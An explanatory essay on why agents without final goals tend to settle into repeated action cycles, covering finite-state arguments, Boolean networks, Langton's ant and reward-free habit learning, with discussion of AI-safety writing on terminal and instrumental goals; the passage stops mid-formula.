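# Why agents without final goals may settle into repeated action cycles, and whether those cycles are optimal

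## What is an agent without a final goal, and what is an action cycle?

An agent without a final goal is a person, animal, robot or program that acts on its own but pursues nothing for its own sake. Most theories of action leave little room for such an agent. Economists and AI researchers usually start with something the agent wants and then work out what it should do to get it. There are reasons to expect that an agent without a final goal will often fall into a routine, doing the same few things in the same order over and over, rather than wander aimlessly. Whether it does so and whether the routine is any good are separate questions, and both depend on what the terms mean.

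### A robot in three rooms

Suppose a small robot is in a flat with a kitchen, a hall and a study, where a door joins each room to the other two. Once a minute, the robot moves to another room or stays put. The robot is the *agent*. Its *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. Here the state is just the room it is in, so there are three states. If its battery could run down, the state would also include the battery's charge. The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. For example, a policy might send it from the kitchen to the hall, from the hall to the study, and from the study back to the kitchen. A robot with this policy repeats these three actions in the same order until something disturbs it. An *action cycle* is a finite sequence of actions that an agent repeats in this way.

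Suppose we change one entry so that the robot goes from the study back to the hall. If it starts in the kitchen, it leaves once and from then on shuttles between the hall and the study. The first move is the *transient*, the behaviour before a cycle begins. The shuttling is an *attractor*, a pattern to which a system returns after a small disturbance. If someone carries the robot back to the kitchen, it will be shuttling again within a minute or so.

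Nothing so far involves a goal. Researchers usually introduce one through *reward*, a number that the agent receives after each action. Suppose the robot's owner awards it 6 points whenever it enters the study and nothing otherwise. The *average reward* of a policy is its long-run reward per step, the limit of (r₁ + … + r_T)/T as T grows. For a robot in a cycle, this is the total reward from one trip round the cycle divided by the number of steps in it, since the transient's effect on the average shrinks to zero. The circuit of three rooms earns 6/3 = 2 points a minute and the shuttle earns 6/2 = 3. No policy earns more than the shuttle, because the robot has to leave the study before it can enter it again. Researchers often use a discounted sum instead of the average. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as Σ γᵏ⁻¹ r_{t+k}, summed from k = 1 onwards, where the discount factor γ (0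 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less.

The reward hypothesis is the claim that a reward can express any goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites a theorem by Bowling and colleagues that a reward function fitting an agent's preferences exists if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The agent must be able to compare any two prospects (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). Independence and continuity govern how it treats gambles, and "temporal γ-indifference" governs how it weighs sooner against later. An agent's preferences need not satisfy all five axioms, and when they don't, no reward function fits them.

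A *final goal*, which writers on AI safety more often call a terminal goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it serves another goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives fun and delicious food as examples of final goals and plastic as an example of an instrumental one, since people make plastic because it is useful, not because they love making it. According to the same page, a well-functioning mind keeps an instrumental goal only as long as it stays useful. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* adds that an instrumental goal's value depends on what happens afterwards, while a final goal's does not, so adding up instrumental values may count the same good twice.

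### Three ways to lack a final goal

The simplest case is an agent with no reward at all, only rules or habits, such as the robot with its three-line table. A *habit* is a tendency to repeat an action in a situation because the agent did it there before. It guides the agent's actions as a written rule would, but the agent learns it from experience.

Other agents have no outside task but do have an *intrinsic drive*, a built-in motive that concerns their own learning, surprise or range of options. If the robot gets a point whenever it enters the room it has gone longest without visiting, it has a crude drive of this sort. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) formally distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic reward. An extrinsic reward is a fixed function of state and action, while an intrinsic reward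 depends on the agent's own policy or on the probabilities with which one state follows another, so it can change as the agent learns. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks whether networks of intrinsically motivated agents could organise themselves "without a shared external objective". In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding assistants a simulated body on an island and set them no task, reward or success condition. Most of these agents had a file that described them as curious and easily bored, so their drive was a written description of their character rather than a numerical reward.

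In the last case, an agent might have many goals, but each serves another and none is final. Suppose the robot wants to reach the kitchen only to get to the hall, the hall only to get to the study, and the study only to get to the kitchen. Every goal is instrumental, and the robot has a reason to pursue each one.

### Is curiosity itself a final goal?

The literature is divided on whether the second kind of agent, the curious one, lacks a final goal or has curiosity as its final goal, and sometimes a single paper describes it both ways. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. They scored each robot by how much its behaviour differed from earlier behaviours, using the average distance to its k nearest neighbours among them, rather than by how close it came to the exit. They describe this search as having "no explicit objective",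 and within a page or so they write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues likewise abandon reward maximisation and, in the same sentence, name a new "goal of behavior", which is to spread out over as many future courses of action and their results as possible. Their agent collects −α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s′|s,a) at each step, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, p(s′|s,a) is the probability that state s′ follows, and α and β are weights. The sum is large when the agent takes an improbable action and reaches an improbable state.

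The formulas support the view that curiosity is simply the agent's goal. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) observes that intrinsic motivation adds to the external reward or replaces it, and that the agent still learns to maximise a single number. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) reads the Ramírez-Ruiz proposal as inverting the usual picture, so that an animal eats in order to go on exploring rather than exploring in order to eat. On that reading, the animal still has an end, which is exploration. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that people treat discovery as valuable in itself, but a different mind could investigate the same odd patch of ground or the same squawking in the bathroom because it had calculated that such information tends to be useful. If that mind's interest is instrumental, people's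 interest is presumably final.

But a goal in the ordinary sense describes some way for the world to be, and novelty does not, because what is new today stops being new once the agent has done it. Lehman and Stanley point out that their search cannot aim at the unvisited regions of behaviour, since nobody knows in advance how to get there. *Subjective functions* (2025) proposes an agent with a standing function, built on expected prediction error, that generates its objectives. It is hard to say whether such an agent's final goal is its current objective or the function that generates them. The argument about novelty does not cover every intrinsic drive, however. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues stress that their agents find certain states interesting regardless of experience, so this interest does not wear off as novelty does.

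The first party seems to be right by the plain definition, because an agent that pursues novelty for its own sake has novelty as its final goal. But this goal doesn't specify an end state, which an observer would ordinarily use to predict where the agent will end up. A curious agent's long-run behaviour is therefore puzzling in much the same way as that of an agent with no goal, so we can consider the two together as long as we remember that the curious agent does have a goal.

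### Why behaviour does not settle it

Watching an agent does not reveal whether it has a final goal, as Rohin Shah (2018) shows in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Shah argues against an inference common in discussions of AI risk. Coherence arguments show that an agent whose preferences break the rules of expected utility theory can lose things it values and get nothing in return. A very intelligent agent would avoid such losses, so it would look like a maximiser of expected utility (the average value of outcomes, weighted by their probability). The inference is that it would therefore have goals.

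Shah accepts everything except the last step. For any policy, we can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The robot on its three-room circuit scores 1 every minute, and any other behaviour would score less, so the robot maximises U perfectly. A robot that only twitches also maximises its own U, as does an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Nobody would suppose that these agents want anything. They all maximise a utility function because U ranks whole histories, including actions, and we can write a ranking that puts any given history first. Since every possible behaviour maximises some function of this kind, doing so can't distinguish agents with goals from agents without them.

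So "no final goal" has to be a claim about how an agent works. Suppose three robots all walk from kitchen to hall to study and back to the kitchen, over and over. The first follows its table. The second has a drive to enter the room it has neglected longest, which produces the same circuit in a three-room flat. The third has an owner who pays it for every completed patrol. Watching them walk doesn't reveal which is which, but interfering with them helps. If someone shuts the door between study and kitchen, the first robot pushes against it indefinitely, while the others go round through the hall. If the payments stop, only the third has a reason to change. These tests give evidence about the mechanism, but strictly speaking they don't defeat Shah's construction, because a complete policy already covers shut doors and missed payments, and U can be written to fit it. Shah allows that an agent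 with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-driven, since a function that an agent can store and consult has to be fairly simple.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2021), in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, accepts the logical point and adds a practical one. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and will pay a little for each exchange. After three payments it holds the fruit it began with. These circular *preferences*, in which the ranking of outcomes forms a loop, differ from the robot's circular *goals*, in which the reasons form a loop but the ranking may not. An agent with circular preferences has some incentive to make them coherent, and Grace thinks that doing so will tend to make it more goal-directed. To do this without outside help, the agent must have preferences,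 notice the fault in them, stand to lose enough to care, take the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its preferences. A robot that only looks up its next move in a table has no preferences, so the incentive does not affect it.

In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asks why so many writers assume that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have a fixed final goal. An agent that already has a fixed goal will protect it, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, but this does not explain how an agent comes to have one. Some replies defend the assumption as convenient, because fixed goals are easier to analyse and a mind whose aims kept shifting would still pursue most of the same useful means. Others expect goals to settle. In one reply, Alice turns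 into a werewolf at each full moon, and human Alice keeps switching something on that werewolf Alice keeps switching off. Both would gain by agreeing on a compromise and sticking to it. Until they do, they repeat an action cycle that comes from two clashing goals, not from the lack of one. A third group rejects the premise and holds that learned values form a shifting mix that depends on the situation. The argument for settling is plausible for agents with strong aims that collide, but it gives little reason to expect the same of agents with weak aims or none. One respondent conceded that the link between a stable mind and a fixed goal is "very much not a theorem".

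In *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused*, Richard Ngo doubts that final goals are a special kind of goal. Some genes that evolved early are now hard to replace because later genes had to be compatible with them. Ngo thinks human values develop in the same way: early values lead to strategies, which become entrenched, and further strategies build on them. If so, one could describe a person by which goals have power over which others, and lacking a final goal would be a matter of degree. A taste for chocolate is hard to explain on this view, since it persists in people who have strong instrumental reasons to give it up.

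### When goals run in a circle

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes a serious proposal for agents with purely instrumental goals. It starts with a baker whose one final goal is a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, the baker does not care if the oven melts. But while fetching cocoa powder, which is only a means, the baker must not break the eggs. Instrumental goals have built-in limits because each has to leave room for the others. If that makes them safer, Wentworth and Lorell ask, "do we even need the terminal goal at all?"

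What such a mind would look like becomes clearer in a drawing, which a commenter on the post supplied in words. Let each goal be a point, and draw an arrow from it to every goal that it serves. A final goal is a point with no arrow leaving it. Now suppose that there are n goals and none is final. Start anywhere and follow the arrows. Since every point has a way out, the walk never has to stop, and since there are only n points, it must have come back to one of them after n steps at most. The stretch between the two visits is a circle. So any finite set of goals without a final one contains goals that, directly or through others, serve themselves. (With infinitely many goals the argument fails, as each could serve the next for ever.)

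The graph can also contain goals that aren't part of any cycle, so the commenter's conclusion that it must contain nothing but cycles is too strong. For example, the robot whose goals form a cycle of kitchen, hall and study might also have the goal of clearing a box from the doorway to get to the hall. It pursues no other goal in order to clear the box, so this goal isn't part of a cycle, but it leads into one, just as the transient leads into an action cycle.

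A cycle of goals resembles an action cycle only in shape, because an arrow in the goal graph means "serves", not "comes next". Suppose a robot keeps its battery full so that its sensors work, and keeps its sensors working so that it will notice when the battery runs low. It can satisfy both goals by staying on the charger, which is an action cycle only if standing still counts as one. A farmer who grows crops to buy seed and buys seed to grow crops may plant something different in a different field every year, so the actions never repeat even though the reasons are circular.

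Even where the goals match the rooms exactly, the circle supplies no push. Let V stand for the value of being in a room, meaning the discounted reward that the robot can expect from there on. If no room carries any reward of its own, the robot on its circuit has

V(kitchen) = γV(hall), V(hall) = γV(study), V(study) = γV(kitchen).

Substitution gives V(kitchen) = γ³V(kitchen), and because γ is less than 1, the only solution is zero for all three rooms. Sutton and Barto state in *Reinforcement Learning* that equations of this form have a unique solution for any given policy. If γ is exactly 1, any value works as long as it is the same for every room, so the goals appear to give each other value. But the total reward is still zero, and an agent that chose by value would rate going round and standing still equally. To get the robot moving, one has to add a rule, such as "on reaching a goal, pursue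 the one it serves", and the robot then moves because of that rule rather than because of the values.

The people who have argued over Wentworth and Lorell's proposal don't expect a routine either. Wentworth and Lorell predict an agent that avoids interfering with others, while a critic in the comments predicts one that turns the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The robot that gets 6 points from its owner for entering the study clearly has a final goal, yet its best policy is to move back and forth between two rooms forever.

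## When must an agent end up repeating itself?

An agent must eventually repeat itself if it and its surroundings together have finitely many states and each state determines the next. Let M be the number of states and F the rule that takes each state to its successor, so that s_{t+1} = F(s_t). The list s₀, s₁, …, s_M has M + 1 entries but there are only M states, so some state must appear twice. Let s_j be the first entry that matches an earlier one, s_i. Then s_{j+1} = F(s_j) = F(s_i) = s_{i+1}, and the same step shows that s_{j+2} = s_{i+2}, and so on forever. The first i steps are the transient, and the next j − i steps, at most M, form a cycle. The robot in the three-room flat has three states, so within three minutes it returns to an earlier state and then repeats the moves it made from there.

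Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) state this result in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* for an agent with a fixed policy in a deterministic Markov decision process, where each action in each state leads to one definite next state. They want an algorithm that earns nearly as much as the best such cycle, even when an opponent changes the rewards arbitrarily from one step to the next. These changes do not affect a fixed policy's cycle, because the policy chooses actions based only on the state. The proof does not use rewards, so the result covers agents with and without a final goal.

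An agent's actions can start to repeat long before its full state does. Suppose the robot carries a clock that counts minutes in 100 binary digits (bits). The clock takes 2¹⁰⁰ minutes to return to zero, so the full state can't recur sooner. But if no entry in the robot's table depends on the clock, the robot's moves still repeat every three minutes. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines convergence in a way that excludes memory with no effect on behaviour. By this definition, an agent's behaviour has converged when the smallest number of states that could produce its future behaviour can no longer fall. For the robot with the clock, this number is three.

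### How long the first repeat can take

The bound of M steps is often far too large to be informative, so it helps to ask how long a typical rule takes. Suppose we choose the successor of each state at random from all M states, once and for all, and then let the system run. After t steps without a repeat it has visited t + 1 states, so the chance that the next step lands on one of them is (t + 1)/M. Aldana, Coppersmith and Kadanoff, in *Boolean Dynamics with Random Couplings*, multiply the chances of avoiding a repeat at each step. The probability of no repeat in the first t steps is

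q_t = (1 − 1/M)(1 − 2/M)…(1 − t/M) ≈ exp(−t²/2M).

Adding up q_t over all t gives the expected number of steps to the first repeat, which is √(πM/2), or about 1.25√M. The same calculation explains why 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. On average, half of these steps belong to the transient and half to the cycle. *Pseudorandomness and Dynamics of Fermat Quotients* (2010) compares these figures with the behavior of a fixed arithmetical rule on the numbers below a prime p. Over thousands of primes, the average number of steps to the first repeat was between 1.238√p and 1.251√p, so the estimate can be accurate even for a rule not chosen at random.

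With a million states, the first repeat comes after about 1,250 steps. With 100 bits of memory, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, and the first repeat comes after about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ steps. At one move a minute, the robot would take 2.7 billion years to get there. Yet a hundred bits is very little memory, less than it takes to store this sentence. So the finite-state argument can't explain why an agent with a rich memory would repeat the same dozen actions within an hour.

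### Where the argument fails

If an agent chooses at random, its current state no longer determines its next one. Suppose the robot leaves the kitchen for good and then tosses a coin every minute to decide whether to move between the hall and the study. It will visit both rooms again and again, but in no fixed order. In general, an agent with finitely many states and fixed probabilities ends up in a *recurrent class*, a set of states that it never leaves and in which it returns to every state. Any states it passes through first are transient, as before. The share of time the robot spends in each room approaches a fixed value, although the sequence of rooms never settles into a cycle. If the coin is a computer's pseudo-random number generator, the generator's internal state is part of the agent's state, so the sequence must eventually repeat, though perhaps not for a very long time.

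An agent with unbounded memory can also avoid repetition. The robot could stay one minute in the first room, two in the next, three in the one after that, and so on, if its counter could grow without limit. Abel and colleagues point out that every agent anyone builds runs on a computer with finite capacity. A real robot therefore can't keep this up for ever, though it can do so for longer than anyone will watch it.

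A changing environment matters only if the changes affect what the agent does. When they do, we can try to restore the argument by counting the source of the changes as part of the state. If the robot goes round its three rooms and a lamp in the hall follows a seven-minute timer, robot and lamp together repeat every 21 minutes. But weather, traffic and other people don't repeat on a short cycle. The *big world hypothesis* is that the world is always bigger than the agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this by making the agent part of an environment with no bound on its size. The theorem no longer applies there, because agent and environment together are not finite, even if the agent is.

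A learning agent may make different moves in the same room, because its policy changes with experience. If the policy is counted as part of the state, the theorem holds again for a finite learner in a finite world. Abel and colleagues do this by including parameters, memory and update rules in the agent state, so learning is one way the state changes. The number of states is then enormous. A neural network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, and 1.25 times the square root of that is a number with about 2.4 million digits. Some learning narrows behaviour much sooner, as when repetition strengthens a habit, but this depends on how the agent learns, not on how many states it has.

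### Why many starting points can lead to a few cycles

Short cycles are easier to explain when the rule sends several states to the same successor. Suppose the robot goes to the hall from both the kitchen and the study. Its state in the hall doesn't record which room it came from, so it follows the same path from then on in either case. When this happens at many states, paths keep merging, and most starting points lead to the same few cycles. The set of starting points that lead to a given cycle is its *basin of attraction*. If the basin includes the states just off the cycle, the agent returns to the cycle after a small disturbance, and the cycle is an attractor.

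A cycle need not attract other states. A robot that always stays where it is has three one-step cycles, one per room. If someone carries it from the hall to the study, it stays in the study. Its rule is *reversible*, meaning that every state has exactly one predecessor, so two different states never lead to the same next state. Under a reversible rule with finitely many states, every state is on a cycle and there are no transients.

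Boolean networks show how much cycle length depends on the rule. Stuart Kauffman introduced them in 1969 as a model of genes that switch one another on and off. A network has N on/off elements, and at every tick each element takes a new value that depends on K of the elements. If K = N and the dependences are random, the network is a random rule on 2^N states. If each element depends on few others, a change to one soon dies out and most elements settle at a fixed value, which Aldana and colleagues call the frozen phase. This phase occurs when K is below 2, if the links are random and all rules are equally likely. Aldana and colleagues simulated networks with N = 15 and K = 1, which have 32,768 states, and hardly ever found a cycle longer than 10 steps. A random rule on the same number of states would have cycles of about 113 steps on average.

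*Critical* networks lie between the frozen and chaotic phases, and a disturbance in them on average neither grows nor dies out. In a critical network with one input per element, each element copies or inverts one other. Bavisetty, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) show in *Permutation theory governs attractors of critical Boolean networks with connectivity one* that the longest cycle in such a network equals the least common multiple of the lengths of the loops in its wiring, or twice that number. Loops of four and three elements therefore give a longest cycle of 12 or 24 steps. For a network of 1,000 elements, the leading terms of their formulas give roughly 400 steps for a typical network and 10³⁶ for the most extreme one. As network size increases, the average over all networks grows faster than the typical length but more slowly than the extreme. Rare networks with exceptionally long cycles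 dominate this average, and random sampling is likely to miss them.

| Rule | Average number of cycles | Typical cycle length |
|---|---|---|
| Random rule on 2^N states | about 0.35N | about 2^(N/2) |
| Frozen network with random links | does not grow with N | does not grow with N |
| Critical network, one input each | about 1.21^N | about exp((ln N)²/8) |
| Reversible network, K = N | about 2^N | about 2^N |

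The number of cycles therefore doesn't determine how long they are. A random rule on 100 bits has only about 35 cycles, but they are extremely long. Critical one-input networks typically have much shorter cycles, but *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential* (2023) proves that the average number of cycles grows as (2/√e)^N, where N is the number of elements. For 100 elements, that is over 200 million. There are so many because different states of the elements in the network's loops never lead to the same next state. An agent with a large memory is likely to fall into one of a few short cycles only if its rule resembles a frozen network, so that most of what it stores either stops changing or stops affecting its next move.

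Aldana and colleagues doubt that exact cycles matter much in large systems, because every element has to return to its earlier value at the same moment, which can take a very long time, and because changing a single rule in a large chaotic network alters the cycles considerably. Noise may also keep a system from ever settling permanently, since, as *Finite-Time Chaos Diagnostics and Noise-Induced Basin Merging in a Two-Dimensional Map* (2026) explains, it can move the system from one basin to another arbitrarily late. These objections are strong against long cycles with small basins but weaker against a short cycle with a wide basin, because an agent pushed off such a cycle will usually return to it before the next disturbance.

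### Langton's ant

Langton's ant is a simple agent that has no goal and apparently always ends up repeating itself. Christopher Langton introduced it in 1986. The ant moves on an infinite grid of black and white cells. At each step it turns right if its cell is white or left if it is black, flips the cell's colour, and moves forward one cell. If every cell starts white, the ant makes symmetrical patterns for about 500 steps and then wanders erratically until around step 10,000. After that it repeats a sequence of 104 steps for ever, moving two cells diagonally each time and leaving a trail that researchers call a *highway*.

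The *highway conjecture* is that the ant ends up on this highway from every starting pattern with finitely many black cells (or finitely many white ones). It was still unproved in June 2026 (Etse, 2026, *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?*). In *Ants on the highway*, Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao (2024) ran the ant at least 100 million times from random 11-by-11 patches, and it reached the 104-step highway every time. They also ran ants with more than two colours, including a four-colour ant that reached a highway within 100,000 steps in only 23% of runs. Nearly all of those highways had a period of 384 steps, but about two in a billion had a period of 928. Gajardo and colleagues therefore think the original ant might have other outcomes too rare for anyone to have seen. Lutfalla (2025), in *Sideways on the highways*, found two ants that build highways from some finite patterns but not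 from others, so the conjecture doesn't extend to all such ants.

Mathematicians have proved that the ant cannot stay within a finite region for ever. Gajardo and colleagues give a short proof. The ant makes a quarter turn at every step, so it moves alternately along rows and columns. It also alternates between the two sets of squares of an imaginary chessboard, so it enters any given cell either always along a row or always along a column. Suppose the ant did stay in a finite region for ever. Its rule is reversible, so it would have to go round a cycle of states and visit each cell on its path infinitely often. Consider a cell at a corner of the area it visits, with only two neighbours inside that area, at right angles to each other. The ant can enter this cell from only one of the two and must leave by the other. But the cell changes colour at each visit, so the ant turns left one time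 and right the next, and one of these turns takes it out of the area, which contradicts the assumption.

Etse gives an upper limit on how long the escape can take. While the ant is inside a region of d cells, each of the region's 2^d possible colourings occurs at most once, so the ant must leave within 2^d steps. For a square with n cells on each side, Etse lowers the limit to (n + 1)!. For a 5-by-5 square, this is 720 steps instead of about 33.6 million.

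Other mathematicians have shown that the ant can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting pattern of colours, and that some questions about its path are therefore undecidable. This doesn't refute the highway conjecture, because these starting patterns can have infinitely many cells of each colour. *Complexity of Langton's Ant* notes that the conjecture would make every such question decidable for finite patterns, because one could run the ant until the highway appeared and then work out the rest of its path.

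The finite-state argument doesn't apply to the ant because its grid is infinite. Its full state never recurs, since a recurring state would confine it to a finite region. Only its sequence of turns repeats, while the trail behind it keeps growing. On a 10-by-10 board whose opposite edges join, the ant would have about 5 × 10³² possible states, so the theorem would apply. Because the rule is reversible, the ant would eventually restore the exact pattern it started with, so the highway could not last.

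A reversible rule can have an attractor on an infinite grid, even though two different histories can never merge, because the ant can leave the differences behind. Two ants that start from different patterns may end up making the same turns over the same local pattern, while the differences between their histories remain in cells they will never visit again. *Langton's Ant from the Ant's referential* (2017) suggests that the highway is an attractor, and the conjecture would imply it. If someone recolours a few cells in front of an ant on its highway, the pattern still has only finitely many cells of one colour. So if the conjecture is true, the ant will end up on a highway again, though it may wander for thousands of steps first.

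## How can repetition strengthen itself without any reward?

Repetition strengthens itself when taking an action makes an agent more likely to take that action again in the same situation. An agent that learns this way can narrow its behaviour to a routine within a few dozen steps, even if its memory is so large that its full state won't recur for billions of years. The psychologist Edward Thorndike called this the *law of exercise*: other things being equal, the more often a response has followed a situation, the stronger the connection between them. The law doesn't involve reward, so it could also hold for an agent without a final goal.

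### A habit rule without reward

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, express the law as a rule for updating numbers. Let H_a be the strength of action a in a given situation, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each choice, the strength of every available action changes to

H_a + α(c_a − H_a),

where c_a is 1 if the agent has just taken action a and 0 if it has not, and the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The bracket is the *action prediction error*, the gap between what the agent did and what its habits would have led one to expect. With α = 0.1, an action that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.55 after one repetition, 0.83 after ten and 0.94 after twenty. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* notes that people's own reports of how strong a habit feels follow the same course, with a fast rise that levels off.

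The rule for learning from reward looks almost the same as the habit rule. If Q_a is the reward the agent expects from action a, and R is the reward it just received for a, then Q_a changes to Q_a + α(R − Q_a). But if R is always zero, the expected rewards all settle at zero and the agent never comes to prefer one action to another. If two actions always give the same reward, an early lead for one of them disappears as both values approach R. Under the habit rule, choosing an action once makes the agent more likely to choose it again, whatever the reward.

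Many modellers nevertheless treat habits as a product of reward. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes this rival account, in which an agent stores the long-run value of each action in each context and acts on those values without working out the consequences afresh. Both accounts can explain why a well-trained animal keeps working for a food it no longer wants. Their predictions differ when acting starts to delay the reward. Well-trained animals tend to keep acting, but a learner that stores values should discover that doing nothing is now more rewarding and stop, as Collingwood (2025) explains in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*.

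Experiments on people and mice also provide more direct evidence. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. More frequent choices in training led to stronger habits at test, and these habits were little related to value-based measures of habit. Collingwood fitted competing models to the mouse dopamine recordings from *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025). Action prediction errors matched the signal in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, better than reward prediction errors did. They also best explained most participants' behaviour in a human experiment with limited response times. These results are good evidence that repetition strengthens an action, but because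 the people and mice had tasks to do, they leave open whether repetition alone would produce a routine.

### Two actions and a tipping point

A small calculation shows when it would. Take an agent with two actions, A and B, whose strengths both start at 0.5, as they do in the version of the rule in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*. Let h = H_A − H_B be A's lead over B. Each time the agent takes A, the lead changes to (1 − α)h + α, and each time it takes B, the lead changes to (1 − α)h − α. The agent chooses by a logistic rule,

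P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−kh)),

where the sensitivity k determines how much a difference in strength affects the choice. If k is 0, the agent tosses a fair coin every time. If k is very large, it almost always takes the stronger action.

The average change in h per step is α(2P(A) − 1 − h). Since 2P(A) − 1 = tanh(kh/2), this equals

α[tanh(kh/2) − h],

and average change stops where h = tanh(kh/2). The point h = 0 always satisfies this equation. Near it, tanh(kh/2) is about kh/2, so a small lead changes by about α(k/2 − 1)h per step. For k below 2 the lead shrinks, because the agent's choices favour A by less than would be needed to maintain A's lead. For k above 2 the lead grows, and two new resting points appear, one with A on top and one with B. At k = 2 exactly, h = 0 is still the only resting point.

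| Sensitivity k | Lead at rest | How often the agent takes the favoured action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 0.71 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 98% |
| 6 | 0.99 | 99.7% |

Nothing in the rule distinguishes A from B, so chance determines which one the agent ends up repeating. With k = 4 and α = 0.1, the agent is equally likely to choose either at first. If it chooses A, the chance of A next time is 60%, and after a second A it is 68%. On average, a lead of 0.1 grows to 0.9 in about fifty steps. The agent then appears to have a firm preference for A, but that preference comes from a few chance choices at the start.

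The takeover is *metastable*, meaning that it lasts for a long time but not forever. Seven choices of B in a row would wipe out A's lead, and the chance that such a run begins at any given step is about one in two million. Longer runs with a few A's among the B's are more likely and have the same effect. Since the chance of B never falls below 1.8%, B will take over if the agent continues for long enough, though a lower learning rate makes this much rarer.

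In the full model of Miller and colleagues, k also depends on the habits. An *arbiter*, a formula that weighs habit against expected reward, gives habit more weight as the habit strengths grow more unequal and less as the expected rewards grow more unequal. Without rewards, only the first effect remains, so k, the agent's sensitivity to its habits, rises as a habit forms. An agent with k just below 2 could therefore keep choosing at random with even odds for a long time, until an accidental run of A's pushed k above 2 and made the habit persist.

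### From single actions to sequences

An agent that always does A has an action cycle of one step. Longer cycles need cues that change as the agent acts. *A new look at habits and the habit-goal interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007) includes both an agent's physical setting and its preceding actions among the cues that can trigger a habitual response. Each cue can then have its own set of habit strengths, and the same calculation applies to each set.

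If the robot in the three-room flat can't stay put, it has two exits to choose from in each room. With k = 4, it comes to favour one exit in each room it keeps visiting, and takes that exit 98% of the time. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of favoured exits. In two of them the robot circles the flat, in one direction or the other, and in the other six it shuttles between two rooms. On average it makes 47 moves between departures from its favoured exits, so it repeats a three-room circuit about fifteen times before taking a different exit.

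Habits make the finite-state argument useful even for an agent with a rich memory. Once each cue has one strong response, the agent almost follows a fixed rule, so the number of cues, rather than the number of states, limits the length of its cycle. With twelve cues, for example, a cycle can have at most twelve steps.

A habit is harder to start when the agent has more actions to choose from. With n equally strong actions, the even mix becomes unstable only when the sensitivity k exceeds n, but an existing habit can survive at a much lower k. With twelve actions and k = 5, an agent that begins with no habits will on average stay without them, while one that begins with a strong habit will keep taking the favoured action about 87% of the time. In a large repertoire, something other than repetition may therefore have to start a habit, such as a reflex, a teacher or an earlier goal, and the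 agent can keep the habit after that cause is gone.

A chain of cues is also fragile, because the agent can slip at every link. With twelve links at 98% each, it completes the chain only about 78% of the time. If the whole run becomes one unit, a single choice starts it and the rest follows. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* describes habits as whole sequences like this, and finds by computational modelling that people learn them through repetition alone. Learning the sequence reduced errors and sped up responses. The paper also cites evidence that the basal ganglia, the group of brain structures that includes the striatum, join individual actions into sequences. But this joining does not by itself imply that reward is absent, because models of learners that plan towards outcomes can also produce habitual sequences, as *Investigating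 habits* points out.

### A robot that wears its own paths

The habit rule needs a list of separate actions, which a body that moves continuously doesn't have. *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) describes a model that works without one. The paper compares the model to a trail across a meadow, where walkers keep the grass short and the short grass attracts more walkers. The meadow corresponds to the space of *sensorimotor states*. Each state is the current readings of all the robot's sensors together with the current settings of all its motors.

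As the robot moves, its controller creates *nodes*. Each node stores a sensorimotor state the robot has passed through, how fast and in what direction that state was changing, and a weight that starts at zero. The controller adds a node only where existing nodes are sparse or weak, so a familiar path doesn't fill up with copies.

The controller steers the robot by averaging over the nodes, and a node counts for more if it is close to the robot's present state and has a high weight. Each node changes the motors in a way similar to the change it recorded, so the robot repeats what it did last time. Each node also adds a sideways pull towards itself, which brings a straying robot back to familiar states. A new node has no effect for its first 10 time units. Without this delay, the robot's most recent movements would outweigh its earlier ones.

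The weights change according to

dw/dt = −1 + 10d,

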